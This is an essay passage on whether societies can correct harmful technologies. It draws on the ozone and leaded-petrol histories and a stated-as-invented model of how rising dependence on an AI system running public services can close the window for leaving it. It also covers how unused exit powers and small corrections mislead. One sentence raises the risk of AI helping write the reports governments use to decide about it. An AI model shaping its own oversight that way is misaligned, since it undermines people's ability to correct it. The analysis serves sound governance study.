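CFCs and related chemicals, once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, thin the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments recognised this as a global problem in the Vienna Convention of 1985 (WMO, 2025) and agreed to limit the chemicals in 1987, 13 years after the warning. The chemicals over Antarctica began to decline about 13 years after that. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, they have since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the ozone hole appeared. The recovery dates in the table are from the same page and come from a 2022 assessment, which expects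 the Antarctic to recover last, 79 years after the 1987 decision.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and in 2026 it was the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). An unusually strong ring of winds around the Antarctic enlarged the 2026 hole. The comparison that matters is between the actual hole and the one that would have formed without the correction. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

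A correction that works can still be set back. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that emissions from ozone-depleting feedstocks, chemicals used to make other products, could help delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The monitoring network that would detect such a delay is also shrinking, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

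Governments were slow to act on early warnings about leaded petrol. Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1922 (UN Environment Programme, *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021), and doctors first warned of its toxic effects nearly a century before the last country stopped using it (Kannampilly, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, 2021). The United States, China and India had given it up by 2002, but Smithsonian Magazine reports that 117 countries were still using it less than 20 years before the last one stopped. A government could protect its own people from lead without a treaty, so the need for international agreement can't explain why so many took so long.

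Both corrections succeeded, so they show that correction is possible but are little evidence of how often it works. They are also imperfect models for AI. Refrigerators and cars could run on substitutes for the chemicals, but AI may be harder to replace, and it could help write the reports on which governments base their decisions about it.

### A window that closes before the correction arrives

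The faster a society becomes unable to do without something, the less time it has to correct it. Suppose a country starts running its public services on an AI system. Leaving the system would mean retraining staff, rebuilding records and putting up with worse services for a while. This would cost 1 percent of national income at the start, and the cost doubles every 3 years as offices close and experienced people retire. The country can afford at most 8 percent. People take 2 years to notice that the system serves them badly, 5 to agree on leaving it, and 8 to build a replacement.

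| Year | Event | Cost of leaving (percent of national income) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system starts | 1 |
| 2 | People notice the problem | 1.6 |
| 7 | Parliament votes to leave | 5 |
| 9 | The cost reaches the limit | 8 |
| 15 | The replacement is ready | 32 |

Leaving stays affordable for 9 years, but the correction takes 15. Parliament has the legal power to leave throughout, nobody defies it, and it votes to leave while the country can still afford to. But by the time the replacement is ready, using it would cost the country a third of a year's income.

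In general, if the cost starts at *c*, doubles every *d* years and is bearable up to *b*, the window is *d* × log₂(*b*/*c*) years. Here that is 3 × log₂(8) = 9 years. For each number, the next table shows the effect of improving it by a factor of two and the value that would be enough if the others stayed the same.

| Number improved | Window (years) | Correction (years) | Value that is enough by itself |
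|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice, from 2 years to 1 | 9 | 14 | None |
| Time to agree, from 5 years to 2.5 | 9 | 12.5 | None |
| Time to act, from 8 years to 4 | 9 | 11 | 2 years |
| Starting cost, from 1 percent to 0.5 | 12 | 15 | 0.25 percent |
| Bearable cost, from 8 percent to 16 | 12 | 15 | 32 percent |
| Doubling time, from 3 years to 6 | 18 | 15 | 5 years |

Slowing the growth of dependence helps most. The window lengthens in proportion to the doubling time, whereas halving the starting cost or doubling what people can bear adds only one doubling time, or 3 years. Better monitoring alone would not be enough for this country, because the correction would still take 13 years even if people noticed the problem on the first day. Halving all three delays would be enough, since the correction would then take 7.5 years.

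Parliament could also vote to slow the growth of the cost. If it banned new uses of the system and further office closures in year 7, and the cost stayed at 5 percent, the country could still afford to leave in year 15. The cost could even keep growing after year 7, as long as it took at least 12 years to double. Members who disagree about the replacement may still agree on such a freeze, and could pass it first.

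The delays in this example are short by historical standards. The ozone correction took about 26 years from the first warning to the peak in ozone-depleting chemicals. With the same starting cost and limit, a society that slow could correct itself in time only if the cost took nearly 9 years to double. Leaded petrol took 99 years from first use to last sale, so the cost would have to take 33 years to double.

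These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how the cost of leaving an AI system grows for a whole country. The cost may not keep doubling. Once a system handles every claim and the last trained caseworker has gone, dependence can hardly increase, and if the cost levelled off at 6 percent, the window would never close. Yearly exit drills would let the minister estimate how fast the cost is growing for her own agency. If the fallback cost 10 million in one year's drill and 20 million in a similar drill three years later, the doubling time would be about three years.

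She would need the result promptly. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the ways people who set and pursue goals lose control. In this example, a figure published two years late would show a comfortable 5 percent when the true cost reached 8 percent.

### Results that look better than they are

The most common mistake is to treat a power that nobody has used as evidence that a society can still be corrected. Suppose the minister's contract lets her take the benefits system back, and no minister has ever done so. The clause may have been unnecessary so far, or it may be useless because no staff could take over. Tran points out that an institution can have a credible way to correct something without ever needing it. The lack of use therefore doesn't show whether the clause would work. A drill would show whether staff could take over, as long as the agency didn't know the date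 months ahead and couldn't borrow staff for it.

A long record of successful corrections can mislead too, if they were all small. Suppose people asked the agency for 100 corrections in the past five years and it made 95. Those 95 changed letters, forms and opening hours, and each moved about 100,000 from one group to another. The five that failed would each have moved 50 million a year from the supplier and the treasury to claimants. The agency made 95 percent of the corrections, but they accounted for less than 4 percent of the money at stake, 9.5 million out of 259.5 million. The small corrections may even have made the large ones less likely by giving people the impression that the agency listens.

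A better test would therefore sort past corrections by how much the people who could have blocked them lost. If no correction in the past ten years has taken anything substantial from a supplier, a ministry or another influential organisation, the record provides almost no evidence about whether a large correction would succeed. One case in which such an organisation fought a correction and lost would be more informative than the 95.

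Complaints can also disappear while the problem remains. If claimants learn that appeals take a year, fewer will appeal, and the agency's figures will show fewer disputes. Tran describes a similar error, in which a system seems successful because the decision left out the evidence against it. The agency could check by contacting a random sample of refused claimants who never appealed, having an independent reviewer decide their claims again, and asking those with good cases why they didn't appeal.
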